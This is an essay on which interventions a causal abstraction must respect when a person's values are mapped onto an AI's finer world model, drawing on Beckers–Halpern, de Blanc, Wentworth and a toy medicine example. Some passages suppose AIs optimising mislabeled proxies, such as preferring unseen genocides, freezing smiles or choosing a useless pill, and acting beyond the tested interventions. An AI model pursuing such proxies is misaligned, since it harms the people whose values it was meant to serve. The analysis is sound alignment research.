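# Which human-level interventions a causal abstraction must respect when human values are transferred to an AI's world model

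## Causal abstraction and the transfer of values

A causal model describes a system using variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. It can be used to work out what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable. Causal abstraction is a relation between a coarse and a fine causal model of the same system. The coarse model abstracts the fine one if, after translating between their variables, the two models predict the same effects of changes. A model of a gas in terms of temperature and pressure can abstract a model of its molecules, and a model of a person in terms of beliefs and desires might abstract a model of neurons.

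Anyone who proposes a causal abstraction has to supply a translation between the two models and specify the interventions under which they must agree. The choice of interventions matters a good deal when the translation is meant to transfer a human's values from the human's coarse model of the world to an AI's finer one.

Causal abstraction was mostly developed for purposes other than transferring values. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) gives three: relating a hypothesis at one level to data at another, explaining neural networks through simpler models, and getting AI systems to learn suitable causal variables from raw data. A definition that works well for these purposes may work badly for transferring values.

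### Values defined in one picture of the world

People value things that are part of their own picture of the world, such as trees, friends and the happiness of strangers. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who publishes on the forum LessWrong, describes the problem this causes in *The Pointers Problem*. He models a person as an agent who maximises expected utility and whose world model is a causal graph. Most variables in the graph are latent, meaning that the person infers them from sense data instead of observing them directly. The person's utility function depends on the true values of these latent variables, not on the person's estimates of them. For example, someone who cares about strangers wants them to be happy even if he never learns whether they are.

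An AI cannot learn a person's values by asking the person to judge how possible worlds look. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person marks down worlds whose pictures include mass graves but overlooks killings that no picture shows, so the AI learns to prefer hidden genocides to visible ones. The AI also cannot simply evaluate the person's utility function in its own model, because the variables the function needs may not exist there. If the AI adopts the person's model instead, it may predict the world badly. Wentworth calls the unsolved problem the pointers problem. Solving it requires an account of which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's head, and of what "correspond" means. He grants that some latent variables correspond to nothing real,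 such as the happiness of ghosts, which a person can still value.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes the same problem within a single agent. He defines an agent's ontology as the model it uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. If a programmer defines the agent's utility function over the states of one ontology and the agent then adopts a better one, the function may no longer apply to anything the agent represents, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. It represents temperature as the movement of atoms, then learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

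De Blanc's remedy was to build a map φ from the new ontology back to the old and score a new state s by U(φ(s)), where U is the old utility function. The map is stochastic, so it can send one new state to a probability distribution over old ones. He chooses φ together with a second map in the other direction, and the two should let each ontology simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old ontology, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the prediction back should give nearly the same result as predicting directly in the new ontology. He measures the gap with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, sums it over every action available to the agent, and adds further terms for the match in sensory predictions.

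De Blanc tried his method on a toy case. An agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes is four squares long, then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map his search found sends the right end of the new corridor to the right end of the old one and splits the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, which matches common sense. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies. It also sums only over the agent's own actions, a choice he did not argue for, so the two ontologies have to agree about the consequences of those actions but are not tested on any other change.

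Causal abstraction allows the same move with richer models. Let the coarse model be the human model, standing for how a person pictures the world, and let the fine one be the AI model. A state map τ sends each state of the AI model to a state of the human model. If u is the person's utility function over states of the human model, the AI can score a state s of its own model by

u(τ(s)).

This rule addresses part of Wentworth's complaint because it scores the state of the world as represented in the AI's better model, rather than the person's estimate of that state. But the rule alone is too permissive, since any function τ yields a score for every state. For example, τ could label people as happy whenever they are smiling, which would reward an AI for fixing people's faces in a smile. τ therefore has to be constrained, and the theory of causal abstraction does this through interventions.

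### Models, contexts and interventions

The most commonly used definitions come from *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018). A causal model has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that gives its value from the other variables. A context is one setting of all the exogenous variables. Beckers and Halpern consider only models without causal loops, so a context fixes the value of every endogenous variable. A state of the model is an assignment of values to all the endogenous variables.

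An intervention sets one or more endogenous variables to chosen values. Formally, it replaces the equations for those variables with constants and leaves every other equation unchanged. For example, if someone fixes a barometer's needle by hand, the weather no longer moves it, and anything the needle influences now responds to the position they chose.

Beckers and Halpern also include a set of allowed interventions in each model, an idea they took from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017). *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* illustrates it with two light bulbs in a room with a window. Suppose nobody can reach the switch and there are no curtains, but anyone can unscrew a bulb. The allowed interventions are then to do nothing, remove the first bulb, remove the second, or remove both. Turning a bulb on is well defined in the equations but is not an allowed intervention.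 *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives other reasons to exclude an intervention. The modeller may have no interest in it, it may have no clear meaning in the coarse model, or it may change only part of what a coarse variable summarises and so have no counterpart in that model.

Besides τ, then, an abstraction needs an intervention map ω, which sends allowed interventions on the AI model to interventions on the human model. Write L(c, i) for the state the AI model reaches in context c under intervention i, and H for the same operation in the human model. Let κ be a map from contexts of the AI model to contexts of the human model. The consistency condition is

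τ(L(c, i)) = H(κ(c), ω(i)), for every context c and every allowed i.

There are two ways to get from a low-level intervention to a high-level state, and both must give the same result. The first is to intervene in the AI model, run its equations, and translate the outcome with τ. The second is to translate the context and the intervention, then run the human model's equations. Lorenz and Tull treat a general form of this equality as the fundamental rule of every kind of abstraction they survey.

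Applying u to both sides shows what the condition does for values:

u(τ(L(c, i))) = u(H(κ(c), ω(i))).

The left-hand side is the score the AI assigns to the predicted outcome of a change i. The right-hand side is the score the person would reach by tracing the corresponding change through their own picture of the world, given the right background facts. The two scores are equal for every i in the allowed set. For an i outside the set, the left-hand side still produces a number, but it need not match the person's reasoning. Human models are seldom accurate enough for strict equality, so Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern develop a version that tolerates error but still compares the two models over a set of allowed interventions.

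### An election with 99 voters

Beckers and Halpern illustrate causal abstraction with a vote on a proposition. The low-level model has one variable for each of 99 voters, one for each of two advertisements that the campaign may air, and one for the total number of yes votes. The high-level model sorts the voters into three groups of 33 (for example, older wealthy voters, soccer moms and young singles) and keeps only the number of yes votes in each group. It replaces the total with a binary variable for which side won. The advertisement variables are the same in both models.

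The state map τ counts the yes votes in each group and determines who won. Only interventions on the two advertisements are allowed, and ω leaves them unchanged. Voters in the same group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities, so airing an advertisement in the detailed model and counting the 99 individual votes by group gives the same distribution of counts as airing it in the coarse model.

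Beckers and Halpern's example does not include utilities, but we can easily add one. Suppose a person thinks about elections in terms of groups of voters and has a utility u that depends only on whether the proposition passes. An AI that tracks individual voters can plan the campaign for this person by scoring each predicted set of 99 votes, s, with u(τ(s)). Its scores will match those from the person's coarser model for any advertisements it considers.

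The example depends on forbidding interventions on individual voters, a restriction Beckers and Halpern call critical. Suppose someone makes voter 3 vote yes. The coarse model has no variable for voter 3, and it is unclear which coarse intervention ω should map this one to.

### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Five definitions of abstraction, each stricter than the last, differ in how freely one can choose the set of allowed interventions and the two maps.

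The loosest is the exact transformation of Rubenstein and colleagues. Their models carry a probability distribution over contexts, and for every allowed intervention on the low-level model, the translated distribution of outcomes must equal the high-level model's distribution under the matching intervention. The modeller chooses ω and the allowed interventions at both levels, but every allowed high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart. Rubenstein and colleagues require this so that the high-level model stays "rooted in reality". If each low-level intervention represents something one could physically do, so does each high-level one. ω must also preserve order. If one intervention extends another, as removing both bulbs extends removing the first, its translation must extend or equal the other's translation.

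Beckers and Halpern object that a convenient choice of probabilities can make unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other. In their example, two unrelated models each put all their probability on a single context and allow no intervention except doing nothing, and either model is an exact transformation of the other. Their uniform transformation removes this dependence on the chosen probabilities by requiring a match for every probability distribution over low-level contexts. They prove that this is equivalent to the existence of a context map κ for which the consistency condition holds in every context, however unlikely. The uniform transformation adds no requirement on the set of allowed interventions, so the modeller can still keep that set small, which lets more models pass.

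The modeller can still choose ω, and Beckers and Halpern show that this freedom can link models that disagree about causation. Take one model in which X₁ causes X₂, so that X₂ always copies X₁, and another in which the two variables are unrelated. The first model allows only interventions that set X₁, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. Let the state map τ leave every state unchanged, and let the intervention map ω pair "set X₁ to 1" with "set both to 1". The outcomes agree, so each model counts as a uniform transformation of the other, even though X₁ affects X₂ only in the first. This is possible because ω pairs a change to X₁ alone with a change to both variables, although τ maps X₁ to itself.

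Their repair is to let τ determine ω. In Definition 3.12 of their paper the construction runs as follows. Take a low-level intervention i and collect all the low-level states compatible with it, that is, all complete assignments in which the variables it sets have the values it gives them. Apply τ to each of these states. If the resulting collection of high-level states is exactly the collection compatible with some high-level intervention j, then j is the translation of i. With [i] for the set of states compatible with i, the requirement is

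τ([i]) = [j].

At most one j can satisfy it. If none does, i has no translation, and no allowed set may include it.

This explains why, in the election example, making voter 3 vote yes has no translation. The number of yes votes in the first group can then be anything from 1 to 33, but an intervention on the coarse model either fixes that number at a single value or leaves it free to range from 0 to 33. Fixing all 33 voters in the group, 20 of them at yes, translates as "set the first group's count to 20", whichever of the 573,166,440 possible sets of 20 is chosen. Setting the total to 60 translates as "the proposition won". The map τ therefore provides translations for many interventions besides the two advertisements in the original example.

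A τ-abstraction must satisfy the consistency condition with this derived map, and its set of allowed high-level interventions must be exactly the translation of the low-level set. The modeller can no longer choose how to pair interventions, but can still choose which translatable ones to include. Beckers and Halpern also require τ to be surjective, so that every state of the coarse model is the image of some state of the fine one. This requirement is meant to exclude a coarse model that copies the fine one and adds a switch with no counterpart in it. Such a model runs like the fine one while the switch is on and can do anything while it is off, but τ maps every fine state to a coarse state with the switch on.

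Wentworth's ghosts are an example of this. If no state of the AI model counts as containing happy ghosts, τ maps nothing to the human-model states that contain them, and the human model cannot be a τ-abstraction of the AI model until someone removes or reinterprets the ghost variable. Under the two looser definitions, the human model could qualify as an abstraction without this change.

Strong abstraction allows every intervention on the coarse model, here the human model, meaning every assignment of values to any subset of its variables. Each of these must be the translation of some low-level intervention, and the two models must agree on all interventions for which τ supplies a translation. In the election example, the allowed interventions include setting all three group counts to 0 while declaring the proposition the winner, which no honest campaign could bring about. Beckers and Halpern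 value strong abstraction because it needs no list of allowed interventions, but they also give examples of useful abstractions that are not strong.

The last definition, constructive abstraction, also requires that the low-level variables can be divided into separate blocks, one for each high-level variable, so that τ determines each high-level variable from its own block alone. There may also be a leftover block that the high-level model ignores. The election has this form, since each group count depends on its own 33 votes and the winner depends on the total. Given such a division, the full set of high-level interventions is available without further conditions, because any high-level variable can be set to any value by setting all the variables in its block. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice.

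*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a constructive abstraction assigns each high-level variable to a block of the low-level model, whereas agreement under interventions does not show where the variable is located. Knowing the location is useful for values. If a person cares about the happiness of strangers, a constructive abstraction identifies the part of the AI's model that determines whether strangers are happy, and an auditor could inspect that part.

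Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps given a few minor technical conditions. Wentworth doubted this in his review, *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. In the discussion beneath the review, he sketched a counterexample in which a low-level model shuffles its variables according to a permutation, which is itself one of the variables, and a high-level model holds the same quantities unshuffled. Every high-level variable then depends on the permutation, so with that τ the low-level variables can't be divided into separate blocks, one for each high-level variable. He was fairly sure of the example and asked readers to look for errors in it. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) also presents strong abstractions that are not constructive. If these examples are correct, an AI model could agree with a person's model under every intervention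 even though the person's concepts have no fixed location in the AI model.

### Whose control?

Strong and constructive abstraction include every intervention in the allowed set. Under the other three definitions, someone has to choose the set, and the literature gives little guidance. Lorenz and Tull report no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation, and Beckers and Halpern leave the matter to future work. The latter describe the allowed set as the interventions one cares about "for some reason or other", such as those on "variables and values that are under our control".

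In the election, the control is clearly the campaign's. The campaign can buy advertisements but cannot directly change what a voter thinks, so two variables suffice. When the coarse model is a person's picture of the world and an AI does the planning, "our" could refer to several parties. The person can carry out some interventions and can picture many more that nobody can carry out. The AI may be able to do things the person can neither perform nor picture. For example, an AI that could write a different message to each of the 99 voters would be making changes that the two-advertisement set leaves out. It would still score those plans using u(τ(s)), even though the consistency check never covered them. *Abstracting Causal Models* does not address this case, since its "our" refers to a modeller who both holds the coarse model and makes the changes. A person who hands planning to an AI still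 holds the coarse model but no longer makes many of the changes, so it is an open question whose interventions, and which of them, the human model has to get right.

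## How the allowed set decides which AI models pass

Every intervention in the allowed set adds a condition that an AI model has to meet. If the set is small, an AI model can meet all the conditions and still get the person's values wrong. If the set is large, perhaps no AI model meets them all, or the only one that does has copied the person's mistakes about the world. Most of this follows from the definitions, and a toy example with 64 candidate AI models shows both problems.

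### Removing an intervention removes a condition

Fix the human model and the three maps τ, ω and κ. Let I be a set of interventions on the AI model, and write Pass(I) for the AI models that satisfy the consistency condition in every context for every intervention in I. Now delete some interventions from I and call the remainder J. (Deleting an intervention on the human model means deleting all of its counterparts on the AI model.) A model in Pass(I) meets the condition for everything in I, which includes everything in J. So

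if J ⊆ I, then Pass(I) ⊆ Pass(J).

Removing interventions from the allowed set never disqualifies a model that had passed. It may allow models to pass that had failed only on the removed interventions. Sometimes no new models pass, because the conditions for the remaining interventions already imply those for the removed ones.

The inclusion still holds if a designer may pick a new context map κ for each allowed set, since the κ that worked for I also works for J. But the interventions are then no longer separate tests, because the same κ must work for all of them. Beckers and Halpern give an example from physics. The detailed model contains an object's velocity, height and mass, and the coarse model contains only its kinetic and potential energy, which τ computes with the textbook formulas. Under the translation rule that τ determines, setting only the mass translates to no intervention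 on the coarse model, because a suitable velocity and height can still produce any pair of energies. Yet an object with mass, velocity and height all equal to 1 has energies of 0.5 and 9.81, and doubling its mass doubles both. No κ can make the coarse model return both pairs of energies for the same context without an intervention.

The coarse model passes once the allowed set excludes changes to mass alone and keeps only doing nothing and setting all three variables together. The smaller set is better in this case because energy is a good summary for many purposes, and a description in terms of energy can't express the deleted interventions.

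### Human-level interventions with no counterpart

Under exact transformation and τ-abstraction, no AI model passes if a designer insists on a human-level intervention that has no low-level counterpart. When τ determines ω, the AI model's equations don't affect this failure, because the translation rule uses only τ and the possible values of the variables. Every candidate with those variables and that τ therefore fails, even one that predicts the world perfectly.

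In an example from Beckers and Halpern, the detailed model is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, and the coarse model keeps only two numbers, the count of black pixels in the upper half and the count in the left half. No intervention on pixels translates as setting one count alone, because the two halves share a quarter of the grid. For example, setting the upper count to 5,000 means blackening the whole upper half, which puts at least 2,500 black pixels in the left half, while the coarse model would still allow a left count anywhere from 0 to 5,000.

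People's concepts overlap in the same way. Someone might think about a town in terms of the number of happy residents and the number of happy children. If the human model has a variable for each, one intervention sets the number of happy residents to zero and leaves the number of happy children free. An AI model in which children are residents has no state with ten happy children and no happy residents.

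One way to solve the pixel problem is to allow only interventions that set both counts at once, to values that some picture could have. Another is to replace the two counts with a single count of the black pixels in both halves, which makes the coarse model a strong abstraction. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, a paper on learning coarse causal models from data, lean towards the second kind of solution. They allow every intervention on the coarse model, to keep it as flexible as possible for later use, and suggest that the low-level variables may need to be regrouped if the matching low-level interventions turn out to be unsuitable. That is reasonable advice for a scientist, who can choose the coarse variables, but it is less attractive for human values, because a person who cares about children in particular loses something if the designer merges them into a count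 of happy residents.

Some definitions are more lenient about interventions without a counterpart. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, study how experiments can test a causal model. They link the world to the model through an "interpretation", which assigns to each real action a set of the model's interventions, possibly an empty one. The model is valid if every action that counts as an intervention has the effects the model predicts for that intervention. An intervention that matches no action adds no condition, so the human model of the town can keep both of its variables.

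The lenient rule seems to fit human models better, since people can suppose many things that nothing could bring about. But it also lets a designer present a long and demanding list of human-level interventions, most of which match nothing in the AI model and so test nothing.

Lorenz and Tull draw a related distinction between downward and upward abstractions. Both translate queries, which are things one can ask of a model, such as the effect of an intervention. A downward abstraction starts from the coarse model and assigns low-level counterparts to all of its queries. An upward abstraction starts from the detailed model and translates only the queries it can. A designer who begins by listing the human-level interventions that matter is working downwards and will notice if one of them has no counterpart, while a designer who begins with what the AI can do is working upwards and could miss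 it.

### Sets too small to tell models apart

At the other extreme, two unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other when the only allowed intervention is to do nothing and a single context has probability 1. The state map sends every state of the first model to the one state that the second model reaches, and the intervention map pairs doing nothing with doing nothing, so the only equation to check holds automatically.

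Beckers and Halpern were comparing models in general and did not discuss values. But suppose the second model is a human model whose one actual state is a world in which everybody is well. Then τ maps every state of the AI model to "everybody is well". The score u(τ(s)) is therefore the same for every plan, and an AI that used this score would have no reason to prefer curing people to killing them.

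If few interventions are allowed, or few contexts have positive probability, the definition barely constrains the coarse model. The model can then behave arbitrarily in any situation that the allowed interventions never reach.

The same thing can happen with models that are clearly related. Xia and Bareinboim describe a cancer drug that patients take in two doses, a month apart. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both doses, and the two doses together help only wealthy patients, who have better nutrition and medical care. A coarse model drops wealth and keeps two variables, whether the patient took both doses and whether the patient recovered. It matches every observed frequency of these variables in the detailed model, so in both models about 85% of patients who took both doses recovered. But if doctors gave both doses to everyone, the coarse model would still predict that about 85%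 recover, while the detailed model would predict 50%.

The two models agree if doing nothing is the only allowed intervention. They still agree if withholding the drug from everyone is also allowed, since both give a recovery rate of 10% in that case. They differ only when everyone is given both doses. A person who cared about recovery and relied on the coarse model would expect a recovery rate of 85% from that plan, while an AI that scored it with the detailed model would expect 50%.

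So the number of allowed interventions matters less than which situations they reach. The earlier pair of models with X₁ and X₂ also shows this, since they passed only because every allowed intervention on the second model changed both variables together. Beckers and Halpern acknowledge that, under those interventions, the two models do in a sense work the same way. Setting X₁ alone in both models ends the agreement, because X₂ changes with it in the first model but not in the second. No choice of context map can remove this difference.

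### A medicine, a patient and 64 candidates

Variables that always move together cause the same trouble when one of them is something a person values. Suppose a person thinks about a patient with three yes-or-no variables. A is 1 if the patient takes a medicine, B is 1 if the patient's pain goes away, and W is 1 if the patient is well. The person believes that the medicine relieves pain and that relief makes the patient well:

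A = context, B = A, W = B.

The person values W and nothing else. The candidate AI models use the same three variables, and τ, ω and κ leave everything unchanged. A again copies the context, but the AI may have learned any other rule for the remaining variables:

A = context, B = f(A), W = g(A, B).

There are 4 possible functions f and 16 possible functions g, which makes 64 candidates. With no tests, all of them pass. The first test compares the models without interventions, only in the context without medicine. The person expects no relief and an unwell patient, so f(0) and g(0, 0) must both be 0, which leaves 16 candidates. Adding the context with medicine, still without interventions, requires f(1) = 1 and g(1, 1) = 1, which leaves 4.

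Suppose people can give or withhold the medicine but have no other way to affect the patient. The performable set is then {do nothing, A←0, A←1}, where the arrow means "set to". The same four candidates pass, because setting A only reproduces the situations in the two contexts. All four have B = A. They differ in what makes the patient well, so they give different predictions for two situations that nothing in the performable set can produce: relief without medicine and medicine without relief.

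| What makes the patient well in the AI model | Relief without medicine | Medicine without relief | Performable set | With B←1 added | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = B | well | unwell | passes | passes | passes |
| W = A or B | well | well | passes | passes | fails |
| W = A | unwell | well | passes | fails | fails |
| W = A and B | unwell | unwell | passes | fails | fails |

Next, the person imagines the pain going away by some other means, such as a heat pack or a nerve block, which adds B←1 to the allowed set. In the context without medicine, the person expects the patient to be well, so g(0, 1) must be 1, and 2 candidates remain.

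The full set, which strong abstraction uses, has 27 interventions here, because a tester can set each of the three variables to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone. One of them is B←0, which blocks the relief. In the context with medicine, the person then expects the patient to be unwell, so g(1, 0) must be 0. Only W = B passes, and it is an exact copy of the human model.

The danger of the performable set is clearest in the candidate with W = A. This model passes every test that people could carry out, but an AI that uses it places no value on relieving pain without the medicine. Given a choice between a cheap heat pack that works and a costly pill that won't work because something else cancels its effect, the AI would choose the pill.

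The candidates can also be read as describing an AI whose model of the world is accurate. Suppose that model contains a quantity that means "the patient has had treatment", which depends on A alone. If τ labels that quantity "well", the AI can predict it perfectly and still pursue the wrong thing. More data about patients could correct an inaccurate model, but it won't correct this label, because the AI's predictions are already right. A comparison in a case where treatment and wellbeing differ would expose the wrong label, but the performable set contains no such case.

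The full set can go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose the medicine comforts patients even when it doesn't relieve their pain, perhaps because they feel looked after. The accurate model is then W = A or B. It passes under the performable set, with or without B←1 added. The full set excludes it, because the person wrongly believes that a patient in pain can't be well. The only model that passes contains the same error, so an AI that used it would predict no benefit from giving the medicine to a patient whose pain it couldn't relieve. The full set therefore requires the AI to reproduce the person's mistake about what causes wellbeing along with the value they place on it.

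A less demanding set can also reject the accurate model. If the medicine cures the underlying illness and pain relief on its own does nothing for the patient's health, the accurate model is W = A, and adding B←1 to the allowed set is enough to reject it. Whether an extra intervention helps depends on whether the person is right about its effect.

A designer could try to make the accurate model pass by changing τ, for example by taking the human variable W from the AI's B, so that "well" means "free of pain". The model W = A or B then agrees with the person under every setting of A and B. It counts as a uniform transformation but not as a τ-abstraction, because τ no longer reaches states in which W and B differ. But the scores now leave out the comfort that the medicine gives, which the person would have wanted the AI to count.

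The three allowed sets in the table are nested only by assumption. If the person can also imagine a drug that cancels the relief, the imaginable set contains both B←0 and B←1, and only W = B passes, as with the full set. If the person can imagine blocked relief but not relief by other means, a different pair passes, W = B and W = (A and B). The definitions also don't guarantee that people can imagine everything they can do, so the performable set need not lie inside the imaginable one.

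### Fixing the translation in advance

The counts of 2 and 1 hold only if the designer decides beforehand which changes to the AI model count as B←1 or B←0. If the designer decides after seeing the results, even the full set no longer constrains which models pass.

Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Sofia is sure that one quantity causes another. She tells Omar to test this by setting the effect to 5, and predicts that the cause won't change. Omar does something that sets the effect to 5, but the cause changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on the cause as well, and asks him to try again. She is satisfied only when an attempt gives the result she predicted, which she takes as proof that she was right.

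In the formal version of Sofia's rule, an action counts as an intervention exactly when it produces the distribution that the model predicts for that intervention. The paper proves that every model that fits the observational data is then valid, whatever interventions are on the list. In the medicine example, all four candidates would pass under the full set. In the candidate with W = A, relieving the pain without medicine leaves the patient unwell, contrary to what the person expects. But a change that sets both B and W to 1 gives the expected outcome, so it counts as pain relief under Sofia's rule and the candidate passes.

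Beckers and Halpern's rule that τ determines ω blocks this move. Since τ leaves every state unchanged here, setting B and W together translates as setting B and W together, and never as setting B alone. The rule has a price, which another result of Jørgensen and colleagues makes explicit. They list four requirements that each look reasonable:

- If an action behaves like an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
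- An action doesn't count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on what else is on the list.
- An action that creates new dependencies between variables doesn't count as an intervention.

They prove that any interpretation that meets all four conditions is Sofia's, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. A test that a model can fail therefore has to drop one of the conditions. The third is worth keeping here, because the argument that a smaller set never disqualifies a model assumes that ω stays fixed as interventions are removed. Letting τ determine ω drops the first condition instead. In the candidate with W = A, setting B and W together behaves as the person expects pain relief to behave, but it still doesn't count as pain relief.

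## Only the interventions people can perform

The least demanding rule requires the human model and the AI model to agree only about changes that people can make. Nobody seems to have defended this rule for transferring values. The case for it below draws on work done for other purposes in statistics, philosophy and simulation.

People learn about causes largely by acting. Someone who flicks a switch and sees no light come on will change their mind about the switch or the bulb, but they can't test their beliefs about what would happen if the sun were half as bright. There is therefore reason to trust the human model mainly where people can intervene. If a designer also requires agreement elsewhere, the AI's model has to match people's guesses. Some of those guesses will be wrong, like the belief in the medicine example that a patient in pain can't be well, and an accurate AI model would fail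 the requirement because of them. When the models disagree about something people can do, an experiment can show which of them is right.

### Causes as possible treatments

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, took the position that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes. He worked with a model due to the statistician Donald Rubin, in which each unit u, such as a student or a plot of land, has two possible responses. Yₜ(u) is the response if u receives the treatment, and Y꜀(u) is the response if u receives the control. The effect of the treatment on u is the difference

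Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u).

A causal effect is the difference between a unit's outcomes under two treatments, which makes sense only if the same unit could have received either one. By this standard, a student's schooling can be a cause of her test score, but her race or gender can't. Holland and Rubin summed this up in the motto "no causation without manipulation".

Holland applied the rule to three explanations of a student's good exam result: her teacher coached her, she is a woman, and she studied. Coaching is a treatment, so it can be a cause. Being a woman is an attribute, and Holland took that explanation to mean only that women did better on average. He had trouble classifying studying because it is voluntary. A teacher can prevent a student from studying, but it isn't clear that anyone could make her study. Much of what people value in others, such as effort or affection, is also voluntary.

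Holland's rule is narrower than the performable set in that it stops some variables from being causes at all, whereas a human model tested only on performable interventions can still include happiness and its effects. The rule is also wider, because its phrase "in principle" allows experiments that nobody would run for practical or ethical reasons, while the performable set excludes those that nobody could run.

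Experiments can also check less than the argument for the performable set implies. Nobody can observe both Yₜ(u) and Y꜀(u), the outcomes for the same unit with and without the treatment, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. A randomised trial gets around this by estimating the average effect over many units. Suppose half the patients given a medicine recover, and so do half of those not given it. The trial would produce these figures if the medicine did nothing, but also if it cured a quarter of the patients and harmed another quarter who would have recovered without it.

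Holland recounts a 1935 dispute between the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman over what it means for a farming treatment to have no effect. Fisher meant no effect on any plot. Neyman cared about the average yield of the whole field and thought effects on single plots "uninteresting and academic". The average may be enough for plots of land, but someone who loves a patient wants to know what a medicine does to that patient. The consistency condition requires agreement in every context, not just on average, so it distinguishes AI models that a trial can't tell apart.

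The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán makes a related demand, that researchers specify the intervention they are asking about. On his Harvard page, he gives the effect of obesity on mortality as an example of a question that isn't a good scientific one. *Does water kill?* (Hernán, 2016) examines consistency in the potential-outcomes sense (not the consistency condition between two models). Consistency in this sense links the outcome researchers observe in people who had a treatment to the outcome those people would have if assigned it. With obesity it isn't clear what anyone would assign, since people can lose weight by diet, exercise or surgery. A designer who followed Hernán would list "phone Anna on Sunday" as an intervention, but not "make Anna happier". Judea Pearl, whose work underlies much of causal modelling, rejects such restrictions, and *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* treats manipulations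 as merely a convenient way to investigate nature.

Peter Menzies and Huw Price went further than Holland in their agency theory of causation (1993), which holds that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. In a later defense of the theory, Price repeats their claim that people's everyday idea of causation depends directly on their being agents who can change things. If that is right, a causal claim has no content beyond what it implies for agents, so an allowed set that covered everything agents could do would leave out nothing causal.

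Critics find the agency theory too centred on humans and ask whether there would be no causes if there were no agents. More recent theories avoid the problem by defining an intervention as a suitable outside influence on a variable, whoever or whatever produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* says such an influence has "no essential connection with human action". Price replies that the agency theory is closer to these theories than James Woodward believed, and that its subjective element survives his criticisms.

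The transfer of values doesn't depend on how this argument is settled. A human model is one person's picture of the world, and it may well be organised around what people can do even if causation itself isn't. But the agency theory applies to free agents in general. An AI that plans and acts may be able to do things no human can, so the theory gives no reason to include only the interventions people can perform.

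### Causal structure from a list of actions

*Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) starts with the available actions and derives the causes from them. The usual definitions are circular, because an intervention on X is defined as an action that affects other variables only through X, but to recognise one we must already know what X affects. With an electrical device, we can find out by opening it and following the wires. We can't inspect gross national product this way, and it is unclear which of the many policies that raise it count as interventions on it.

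Their solution begins with a set of elementary actions. X causes Y if every action in the set does one of two things:

- It changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y.
- It preserves X and changes the relation between X and Y.

In the statistical version of the definition, the relation is P(Y|X), the probability of each value of Y given the value of X. Suppose a child places a ball on a sloping track at position X, and a sensor further along measures its speed Y. Replacing the child with an older one, who tends to start the ball higher, changes P(X) but preserves P(Y|X). Moving the sensor changes P(Y|X) and leaves P(X) the same. The starting position therefore causes the speed. For the speed to be the cause, some simple action would have to change P(Y) while preserving P(X|Y). In practice, someone would have to change both the child's behaviour and the sensor, and tune one change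 to the other.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia prove that, under mild conditions, an action that shows X causes Y can't also be consistent with Y causing X. If X and Y have the same finite number of values, every combination has positive probability, and the matrix of these probabilities is invertible, then changing P(X) while preserving P(Y|X) must change both P(Y) and P(X|Y). With more than two variables, a causal graph is valid if each elementary action changes at most one variable's conditional distribution given its direct causes.

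The definition can have surprising results. Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls, and the only permitted actions are swapping a red ball for a blue one, swapping a blue ball for a red one, adding a red ball, and removing a red ball. Under the definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red balls. Swaps change the blue count and preserve the rule that red equals the total minus blue, while adding or removing a red ball changes the total but not the blue count. If players could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the number of red balls would cause the number of blue balls. The same swaps count as interventions on blue in the first game and on red in the second.

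This breaks the earlier requirement that whether an action counts as an intervention shouldn't depend on what else is on the list. Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that this dependence may be worrying, but see no way to avoid it when nobody can inspect the mechanism. If the performable set is defined their way, gaining an ability could change which variable an existing test is about, as well as add a new test. The argument that a larger set only removes AI models would then no longer apply.

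Circumstances can also reverse the causal direction. In another of their examples, people can add rabbits to a hutch, put in more food, or give the rabbits an appetiser. When food is plentiful, adding rabbits raises the total eaten but not the amount each rabbit eats, while the appetiser raises both, so the amount each rabbit eats is the cause of the total. When food is short, adding rabbits lowers the amount each rabbit eats but doesn't change the total, while adding food raises both, so the total is the cause of the amount each rabbit eats.

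The most relevant case for abstraction involves averages. Suppose X₁ causes Y₁, while Y₂ causes X₂, and the coarse variables are the averages of the two X's and of the two Y's. Someone who can change only X₁ and Y₁ will conclude that the X average influences the Y average, while someone who can change only X₂ and Y₂ will conclude the reverse. Janzing and Garrido Mejia infer that the causal direction depends on the available actions as well as on the system.

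Suppose a person can act on the first pair and an AI can act on the second. The person's coarse model has an arrow from the X average to the Y average, and the AI's model can match it for every action the person can take. But if the AI raises the X average by raising X₂, the Y average doesn't change, contrary to the person's model, even though neither party is mistaken about its own actions.

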